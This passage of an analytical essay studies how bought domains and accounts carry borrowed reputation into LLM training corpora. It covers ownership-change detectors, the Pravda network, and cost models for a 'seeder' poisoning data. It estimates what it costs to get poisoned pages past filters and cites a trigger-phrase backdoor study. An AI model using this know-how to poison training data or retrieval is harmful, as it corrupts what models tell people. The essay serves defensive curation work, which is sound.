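*DomainHarvester* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2025) used signs of change to build an allow-list of safe domains that few people visit. In a trial in autumn 2022, a crawler collected the domains linked from the websites of the world's 2,000 largest companies each week. The system labelled a domain untrustworthy if its name servers had changed or disappeared since the previous week, or if it had lost more than half of its links from those websites. Expired certificates, failed connections and parking pages also counted against it. A model then learned what the untrustworthy domains had in common and rejected others that resembled them.

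In the last week of the trial, the crawler found 103,255 domains. The system labelled 1,498 of them untrustworthy, including 519 because of their name servers, and set aside another 1,498 to train the model. The model rejected 86,619 of the rest, which left 13,640 on the list. At least two security scanners flagged 0.3% of the listed domains as malicious, compared with 1.1% of the 10,000 most popular domains in a widely used ranking. The list was therefore fairly clean, but it included only about 13% of the domains the crawler had found.

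The 519 domains were about 0.5% of the total. If a different 0.5% of domains changed name servers each week, just over a quarter would get the label within a year. Most of those changes would presumably be ordinary maintenance. Chiba and colleagues accept that the system excludes legitimate changes, since an allow-list can omit good sites and still serve its purpose.

The results also varied widely. A version that started from Japanese companies listed 46,385 domains one week, 2,703 the next and 15,058 the week after. The number of domains labelled for visible changes stayed close to 2,000 throughout, so the swings must have come mainly from the model and its strict cut-off.

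### Setting a minimum age

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* presents a simpler rule as part of a system that protects a website's visitors. A small program in the visitor's browser checks each request with the website's server before sending it. Under the rule, the server can block requests to any domain registered too recently, unless the website's owner has made an exception. A re-registered domain counts as new, however old its links are.

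To see how often such a rule would get in the way, the researchers took copies of home pages from ten Common Crawl archives covering about a year. All ten archives contained the home pages of 85 websites from their sample. For each website, they found the most recently registered domain it linked to. Forty-five of the websites never added a link to a newer domain during the year.

Some of the others had good reasons to link to young domains. The US Postal Service linked to a 424-day-old site for its parcel lockers, and a Dominican company linked to one of its own services after 14 days. Kottke.org, a long-running blog, links to so many different websites that the researchers could find no steady pattern. The rule would suit a bank's home page much better than a blog or a news site.

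The trial shows that the rule would cause few interruptions on many websites, but it did not test how many sales the rule would catch. A domain auctioned before deletion would pass because it keeps its original registration date. A re-registered domain would pass once it had been held long enough, although a buyer like Sable Squirrel, which wants the old site's visitors, would lose some of them by waiting. The checks added 250 to 400 milliseconds to the first visit to a page. That delay matters to a shop, but not to a curator, who could check each domain once per crawl.

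### Reconstructing periods of ownership

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues tried to work out when each registration of a domain began and ended, using registries' published registration dates, daily lists of active domains and their own daily lookups. If a domain was missing for at least 80 days, about as long as a lapsed name takes to reach deletion, they assumed its registration had ended. They ignored shorter gaps unless a new registration date showed that the name had been registered again.

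They then looked for records in other systems that had outlived the registration they depended on:

| System | When it checks control of the domain | Share of records that had outlived the registration |
|---|---|---|
| Website certificates for new domains | At issue, with an expiry date | About 2.7% |
| Maven Central, the library of Java components | Once | 15.2% |
| Ethereum Name Service, older method | Once | 23.8% |
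| Ethereum Name Service, newer method | At every use | None, by design |

These shares include domains that nobody has registered again, so they don't measure purchases. They show that a system's design determines how long residual trust lasts. None of the outdated entries made with the older Ethereum method had been replaced, and half were at least 1.9 years old. Certificates usually expired within 90 days, which helped much more than cancellation, since issuers cancelled only 4.3% of the outdated ones early.

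Like Infoblox's method, this one misses a sale that leaves the registration running, because it detects only new registrations. Privacy rules have removed most registrants' names from public records, so the researchers could not look for a new name instead. Germany's .de registry also omits registration dates. The researchers are seeking complete records from a large registry to find out how accurate their reconstruction is.

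They advise checking control of the domain at every use or, failing that, giving each record an expiry date. A curator could do the same with a list of trusted websites. Lapses cluster around the anniversaries of registration, so an annual check would catch many of them.

### Signs of a new identity on an account

No public register records when an account changed hands, so researchers look for a change of identity instead. In *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020) compared old and new copies of Twitter profiles from an archive of 1% of all tweets. They trained a model to find accounts that had taken on an unrelated identity or purpose while hiding their past, and it flagged about 106,000 possible cases.

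Such changes were more likely after a period of silence and the deletion of old tweets. One account in the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election was named Pen_Air, then Blacks4DTrump. Under the second name it grew from 1,200 followers to 9,000. Eleven months later it deleted all its tweets and began posing as an American with far-right views.

Each of these signs has limits. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found accounts whose first visible tweet came at least three years after their creation. They suspected that someone had renamed and emptied the accounts, but could not prove it without the old names. Elmas and colleagues note that some new owners leave the old posts in place. An abrupt change of subject can be innocent, as when the @POTUS account passes from one American president to the next.

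A new identity doesn't prove that an account was sold, because the original owner may have reinvented it. A buyer can also keep the old name. Facebook keeps a log of earlier names, but Reddit doesn't let users change theirs, so outsiders can only look for gaps in posting, deletions and changes of subject. A curator who receives the text of comments without author information can't check any of these signs.

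### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a corpus draws on 100,000 websites, 1% of which were bought for their reputation. A detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. All three percentages are assumptions, and nobody knows how common such purchases are in a crawl.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought for its reputation | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All other websites | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

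Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged websites, about 15%, are what the curator wanted to find. The other 4,950 might include the site of a renamed company, a newspaper's site sold to a competent publisher, and a dead site's archive rescued by a fan. The fan's site is especially hard to distinguish from a bad purchase because it also has a new creation date, new name servers and a gap in its history.

A curator can improve these odds by starting with a smaller group of likely candidates. The language model that Cuevas and colleagues used to find repurposed YouTube channels had a false-positive rate of 4.9%, but they ran it only on the 0.73% of channels that had changed their handles. About a third of those were repurposed, so roughly nine in ten of the model's flags would have been correct.

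Requiring two signs instead of one also reduces false alarms. If a second test also flagged 5% of honest websites, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the 4,950 false alarms would fall to about 250. The actual drop would be smaller, because a company that rebrands may change its name servers and its text in the same week and fail both tests.

### What to do with a flagged site

A curator who drops all the flagged websites in the example loses 5% of the honest ones. These would mainly be sites that have been renamed, sold or rescued, and a corpus could lose much of what they publish, even if 5% may seem small to someone who already discards most of a crawl. The curator should at least keep pages that a crawler copied before the change, since the new owner didn't write them.

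Discounting the earlier standing is milder. The charity in the first example had a harmonic centrality of 23, all from old links. If a crawler ignored links from before the sale, the casino would start at zero, like any other new site. So would an honest successor, but it could earn the links again. A second Google patent, *Modifying ranking data based on document changes* (Google Patents), applies a similar idea to users' behaviour. The method measures how far a page differs from an earlier version and weights past visitors' choices accordingly.

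Common Crawl's map shows only whether one domain links to another, so to identify old links, its engineers would have to compare maps from before and after the sale. Google's 2005 patent application suggests treating a link as fresh if the page that contains it has been updated since the link was added, because an editor would probably have removed a link that was no longer good. This method would fail if, for example, a council corrected the opening hours on a page without checking its links, and one of them led to a domain now used by a casino. The old link would then count as fresh.

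The third option is to ignore the site's past and judge only the new text. Quality classifiers already do this, and it doesn't require detecting a change of hands. It catches crude casino pages but is poor at catching false claims in good prose.

For an ordinary web corpus, the best default is probably to discount a flagged site's earlier reputation and judge its text, because a false alarm then does little harm to an honest site. Most of the discounting has to happen in the crawler, since the documented filters don't use a site's reputation. Dropping a flagged site makes more sense when a curator chose it by name for a collection of trusted sources. The curator included it because of the previous owner's reputation, and a change of owner removes that reason until somebody reviews the site again.

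### Credibility scores that would make links worth more

Some researchers want to give links a larger role in judging sources. Kondrup and colleagues trained models to predict a website's credibility from its text and its place in Common Crawl's network of links. Each map of the network contains 45 to 51 million domains and at least a billion links. The models learn from a domain's neighbours and performed best when they included domains as far as three links away.

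In one test, the models predicted experts' ratings of news sites on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, they sorted domains into reliable and unreliable. The table gives the best result on each test for December 2024.

| What the model used | Average error in the rating | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same answer every time) | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| Best earlier method | 0.145 | 56.0% |
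| Links only | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text only | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

The drop in error from 0.162 to 0.107 reported in the paper's summary is measured against a language model that saw only the domain's name. The improvement over the best earlier method is smaller. The sorting test is also narrower than it sounds, because about 98% of the labelled domains come from collections made for detecting phishing, in which fake websites steal passwords. A model that learned only from the misinformation labels sorted 47.1% of all domains correctly, which is worse than giving the same answer every time.

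Links still added a good deal of information beyond the text, so a curator might reasonably want to filter by such a score. That would change the market for borrowed reputation. At present, a bought link can help a page get into the crawl but doesn't help it pass the documented filters. Under a filter based on links and text, an expired domain with links from councils and hospitals could score better than a new domain with the same article, and link sellers could offer customers the same advantage. Kondrup and colleagues report no test with bought links or domains that had changed hands.

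The design could favour a buyer in two ways. Experts rate a news site under its domain name, so the rating stays with the name after a sale until somebody revises it. Averaging the score over three months makes it more accurate for stable sites, but in the first month after a sale, two thirds of the average would still come from the previous owner's time.

The links are also unreliable on their own. A model that used only links and was trained on October's map sorted 73.0% of domains correctly in October but 47.5% in November. Kondrup and colleagues attribute the drop to monthly changes in the web's links. With text included, accuracy fell only from 81.4% to 81.2%. A curator who adopted the score would therefore have good reason to keep the text, and a buyer would then need convincing articles as well as links.

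Chatbots that look up documents as they answer may come to use similar scores. *AuthRank* (2025) scores reports on cyber threats using PageRank and their authors' credibility, which could give an established author's account a resale value that it lacks in training data. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests taking reliability scores from large credibility datasets, but leaves to future work a test in which an adversary puts a trusted source's label on misleading content. The buyer of a respected domain wouldn't need to forge that label, because the dataset would already link it to the domain name.

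## Does the price of reputation limit a seeder?

Someone who finds the trade in old names reassuring might argue as follows:

1. A seeder needs reputation to get text into a training corpus.
2. A seeder without a reputation has to buy one at the market price.
3. That price is high enough to deter most seeders.
4. Curators can raise it by accepting text only from reputable sites.

The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites, is a good test case. It has published millions of articles but seems to have few readers, and several research groups believe its operators want to influence language models.

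### How far a site gets without a reputation

The network's first sites for western countries used newly registered domains. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, dates four of the five registrations to 24 June 2023 and the fifth to February 2023. By 19 September, the five sites had published 152,464 articles, all copied from sources such as Telegram channels and Russian news agencies. If each domain cost $12, the operators spent $60 on domains, or about 0.04 cents per article.

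*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found only 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl's archive in November 2024, but roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, and suspects that the crawler had also begun to treat the domain as more valuable. If so, a site's standing in the network of links does affect how much Common Crawl collects from it, and a new site may have to wait a year or more to acquire that standing.

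Nobody has shown that any model was trained on those 40,000 pages. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known articles to see whether it would complete them word for word. But the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed.

The same test recovered nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023. DFRLab concludes that being archived doesn't guarantee a place in the training data. That is true, but the test can't show that Meta left those pages out, because models can't recite most of the text they are trained on.

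Once a crawler has a page, the documented filters, apart from blocklists, depend on the page's text and not on the site's standing. They let through a great deal from sources that many curators would distrust. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents 118 million state media articles extracted from two open training corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, by matching the domains of known outlets. These articles show that a site can pass the filters without a reputation for independence, but they don't show how a new site would fare, because many of the outlets are long established.

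### Links that nobody had to buy

*Link by link* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found 919 sites outside the Pravda network that linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. The researchers reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. About 81% of those pages treated the Pravda article as credible, and only 3% explained that it came from a Russian-aligned operation. The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes were among the outlets that treated the articles as credible.

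At BuzzStream's average price of $179 per link insertion, 919 links would have cost about $164,500, though outlets of that rank seldom sell them. ISD reports no payments. It suggests that writers looking for sources on Russia and Ukraine come across the network because it publishes so much about both countries. About 40% of the linking pages mentioned either country in their headlines.

Links from critics help too, because harmonic centrality counts them like any others. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, linked to a Pravda article while explaining what the network was. The links appeared over much the same period that Common Crawl began crawling the English site more. They may have raised the site's priority, but the site was also publishing more, which could explain the increase.

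Volunteers and anonymous users supplied other links. VIGINUM found that a Wikipedia user had added two Pravda articles as sources to a French page about the Red Sea the day after the page was created. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Pravda sites were also cited in X posts and in Community Notes, which add context to other users' posts. Some of these citations supported pro-Kremlin claims, and others were used to debunk them.

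A seeder can also imitate a reputation. *Local News Hijacking* (Lepird and Carley, 2025) reviews seven cases of outsiders running supposedly local news sites, several of which used the names of defunct newspapers. One Russian site took the name of the Chicago Chronicle, which closed in 1907 and so never had a domain to sell. An Indian campaign created 265 sites, most of them named after defunct papers. EU DisinfoLab (2020) later counted more than 750 fake outlets and over 550 registered domains in that campaign. The campaign had also revived defunct organisations with UN accreditation, so it borrowed standing with diplomats and officials as well as with readers.

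### Whether influence campaigns buy old names

None of these investigations describes a campaign that bought aged domains to get text into training data. Most of the campaigns registered new domains or made their own accounts.

Pravda kept its spending on domain names low as it grew. According to EDMO's *Russian disinformation network “Pravda” grew bigger in the EU* (2024), an analysis by a European network of fact-checkers, the operators registered nearly all the domains for a single year. They launched sites for at least 28 countries in one week of March 2024. ISD describes the later network as one central domain with dozens of subdomains, which the owner can add without registering another name.

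CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, ages its own domains. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted at least 300 new sites that year. The operators register domains in batches, then probably leave them idle or fill them with machine-written articles until they have a story to plant. They registered 35 American-themed sites on 29 January 2025, but by September only six had carried the network's own stories or been promoted on social media. DomainTools' *Domain Registrars Powering Russian Disinformation* (2025) also reports that Russian operators now register domains months ahead to make them look more legitimate. It says they increasingly hijack legitimate websites too, which gives them a real reputation without having to buy one.

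Software can do similar work for accounts. DomainTools describes leaked files from Okenit, a Russian contractor, about Lemmings, a program that creates and manages fake personas online. It automates phone verification and email accounts, and its developers tested it on Reddit. An organisation with such a tool has less reason to buy aged accounts. The Paraguayan account that passed to an affiliate of the ruling party was allegedly sold, but the affiliate presumably wanted its 22,000 human followers.

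The closest thing to a paid placement that reached a model comes from Chinese state media. In March 2023, China Global Television Network issued a press release about its Iraq War documentary, and Llama could reproduce the release almost word for word. DFRLab links it to Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms whose websites also carry paid press releases. Common Crawl had saved only empty pages from the group's ordinary articles, because its crawler doesn't run the scripts that load their text. The press releases didn't need those scripts, so the crawler's ability to read them explains the difference at least as well as reputation does. The broadcaster may also have wanted only publicity.

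This record may be missing careful buyers of old domains. Investigators often find a network through sites that share a server, a design or a registration date. Someone who bought a few unrelated domains at auction, kept their original creation dates and imitated the old websites would leave fewer such clues. The evidence shows that large campaigns have managed without buying old names, but it doesn't rule out that some seeders buy them.

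### What each accepted page costs

Suppose a seeder puts *N* pages on a domain that costs *D*, pays *w* to write each page, and gets a share *a* of them past the text filters. Then

$$\text{cost per accepted page} = \frac{D + Nw}{Na}$$

If a seeder puts 200 pages on each domain, pays 5 cents to write each page, and has one page in ten accepted, the writing costs $10 per domain and 20 pages are accepted. With a new domain at $12, each accepted page costs (12 + 10) ÷ 20 = $1.10. With an expired domain at $18.87, the median on Dynadot's marketplace, it costs $1.44. With a domain that has a distinguished history, at the $2,700 average that Infoblox found for Sable Squirrel, it costs $135.50.

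Only the two prices for used domains come from market data. The other inputs are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out hosting, renewals and the seeder's time. It also assumes that crawlers and filters treat the three sites the same way. Using an aged account changes the cost little. At $17, the median asking price for an X account, the cost is $1.35. A guest post is much more expensive because the buyer pays for every page. If each post costs $461 and one in ten is accepted, each accepted page costs about $4,610.

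Whether these costs deter anyone depends on how many pages a seeder needs. DFRLab cites a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 with two British partners, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. At the costs above, 250 accepted pages would take about $275 with new domains, $361 with ordinary expired ones and $34,000 with distinguished ones. The last sum would stop a hobbyist, but it is less than a tenth of what Sable Squirrel demonstrably spent. But the models in the study learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and changing what a model says about a war could take far more text.

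### Which results survive other assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | New domain, $12 | Ordinary expired domain, $18.87 | Distinguished domain, $2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.10 | $1.44 | $135.50 |
| 20 pages per domain | $6.50 | $9.94 | $1,350.50 |
| 20,000 pages per domain | $0.51 | $0.51 | $1.85 |
| $5 to write each page | $50.60 | $50.94 | $185.00 |
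| One page in 100 accepted | $11.00 | $14.44 | $1,355.00 |

An ordinary expired domain never costs much more than a new one. Its price is 57% higher, and any money the seeder spends on writing makes the percentage difference in cost per page smaller.

The high cost of a distinguished domain depends more on how many pages the seeder publishes and what each one costs. In the first row, a distinguished domain costs 123 times as much per accepted page as a new domain, but it costs less than four times as much if the seeder publishes 20,000 pages or pays $5 for each. A site of 20,000 pages is realistic, since Common Crawl archived about twice that many from Pravda's English site. A high domain price therefore limits someone who wants a few pages on each of many sites much more than someone who fills one site with text.

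Crawlers may also favour older domains. If a new site were less than 76% as likely to be crawled as an ordinary expired domain, the expired domain would be cheaper. A distinguished domain would be worth its price only if the new site were less than 1% as likely to be crawled. Even then, the seeder might do better to buy the new site a link, since one insertion at $179 brings the cost to $10.05 per accepted page.

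A seeder may also be able to pay less than the $2,700. Casinos bid for visitors and search rankings, which a seeder doesn't need, so a seeder can look for well-linked domains that casinos ignore. A buyer can also use one domain for two purposes. Infoblox lists samefacts.com, once a long-running policy blog, among the domains that now carry football streams. If its owner also published articles there for language models, the domain would cost nothing extra. Nothing suggests that Sable Squirrel does this.

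### Rules that could raise the price

A curator who required every domain to be several years old would raise the seeder's cost from $1.10 to about $1.44. Requiring a minimum number of links would add similarly little, because neither age nor links made much difference to prices on Dynadot's marketplace. Instead of buying an aged domain, a patient seeder could keep a new name for a second year at $12, which would bring the cost to $1.70. CopyCop already holds names in reserve.

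A rule that required an established reputation, such as links from universities and national newspapers, could raise the cost to $135.50 for a seeder who had to buy that reputation. It would also exclude a volunteer group that began publishing its river surveys last year and would probably never think of buying an old charity's domain. Like Friedman and Resnick's entry fees, the rule would shut out some legitimate newcomers while admitting a seeder who could pay.

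Pravda might pass such a rule without paying. ISD's examples of sites that linked to it include the Washington Post and George Mason University. A curator would have to read the linking pages to learn whether they recommended Pravda or warned against it.

Curators can also block known domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network by name, along with other domains under EU sanctions. They also used public and custom lists of disinformation sites. If curators removed 90% of a seeder's domains before training, the seeder would need ten times as many, and the cost with new domains would rise from $1.10 to $11.00. This is a much larger increase than an age rule produces, and honest new sites stay in unless someone lists them by mistake. The blocklist would have to catch more than 99% of the seeder's new domains to make them as expensive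 as distinguished ones.

A curator can't block a domain until someone has identified it. VIGINUM exposed the first western Pravda sites in February 2024, and the operators launched the 28 national versions the following month. Blocking also misses the same claims on respectable sites. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) used trained coders to check 2,183 search results in nine languages for recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported one of these narratives, because many were on mainstream sites.

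Checking the text helps somewhat. The best language model Tonneau and colleagues tried scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every such page without a false alarm. Their sample came from search engines, so results might differ on a training crawl.

A stricter quality filter may not raise the price for long either. Suppose a seeder responds by spending 50 cents on each page instead of 5, and half the pages pass. Each accepted page on a new domain then costs $1.12, almost the same as before.

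### What Google's policy would add

Google's rule on expired domain abuse might not work for a curator, because it depends on the buyer's motive and the content's value, and a seeder may not care about search rankings. If the seeder's articles are original and readable, the site can also look like the new, people-first sites that Google allows on old domains. An article can be mostly useful and still contain the one false claim that the seeder wants a model to learn.

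Google's penalty doesn't affect training data either, because Common Crawl runs its own crawler and keeps its own copies. A curator can't import Google's penalties, because Google doesn't publish a list of the domains it has penalised under this rule. The curator would have to infer each buyer's motive, as Google does, but without Google's data on how people use the site.

If the rule works, it could even make expired domains cheaper for seeders. Casinos and link sellers bid for old names partly because of their search value. If Google removed that value, they would bid less, and prices would fall for a seeder who only wanted the links for crawling. Dynadot's median price hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but it mostly reflects names that nobody buys for their history, so it isn't evidence either way.

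Demotion might still help curators indirectly. VIGINUM found a Pravda site at the top of Google's results for a narrow query about current events. If writers find Pravda articles by searching, demoting the sites would reduce new links to them, and perhaps visits from Common Crawl. But the five sites VIGINUM described had new domain names, so Google would have to act against them under a different policy, such as the one on scaled content.

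### Why a seeder might still pay

A cheap new domain is of little use to a seeder if nobody links to it. An established name can attract readers who quote its articles, and each quotation gives a crawler another copy to find. DFRLab's tests provide weak evidence of this. Llama completed a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word, but reproduced nothing from the Doppelgänger site. RT had a large audience, and other sites may have copied the article, but DFRLab attributes the result to Common Crawl having archived it at least 17 times that year. One article is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

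A bought reputation could also last longer than a seeder needs. Ostendorff compared Common Crawl's rankings of the same sites up to about 15 months apart and found correlations above 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. He didn't look specifically at sold domains. Still, a buyer who got a high rank along with the domain would probably keep it through several monthly crawls, while a new site might spend those months building its rank.

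Reputation may matter more for chatbots that search the web as they answer. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. Demos warns of false material placed on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will rely on it.

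A seeder may not need to look credible on subjects that few others cover. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, examined 128 answers on contested subjects from each of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten answers. The questions concerned topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so a site could supply the answer without outranking other sources.

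The strongest reason to pay for a reputation is that large developers' private filters may favour established sites without the developers disclosing it. The preference would have to be extreme to justify the price. If a filter accepted all 200 pages on a distinguished domain, each would cost $13.55. A new domain would still cost less per accepted page unless the same filter accepted fewer than about one in 120 of its pages.
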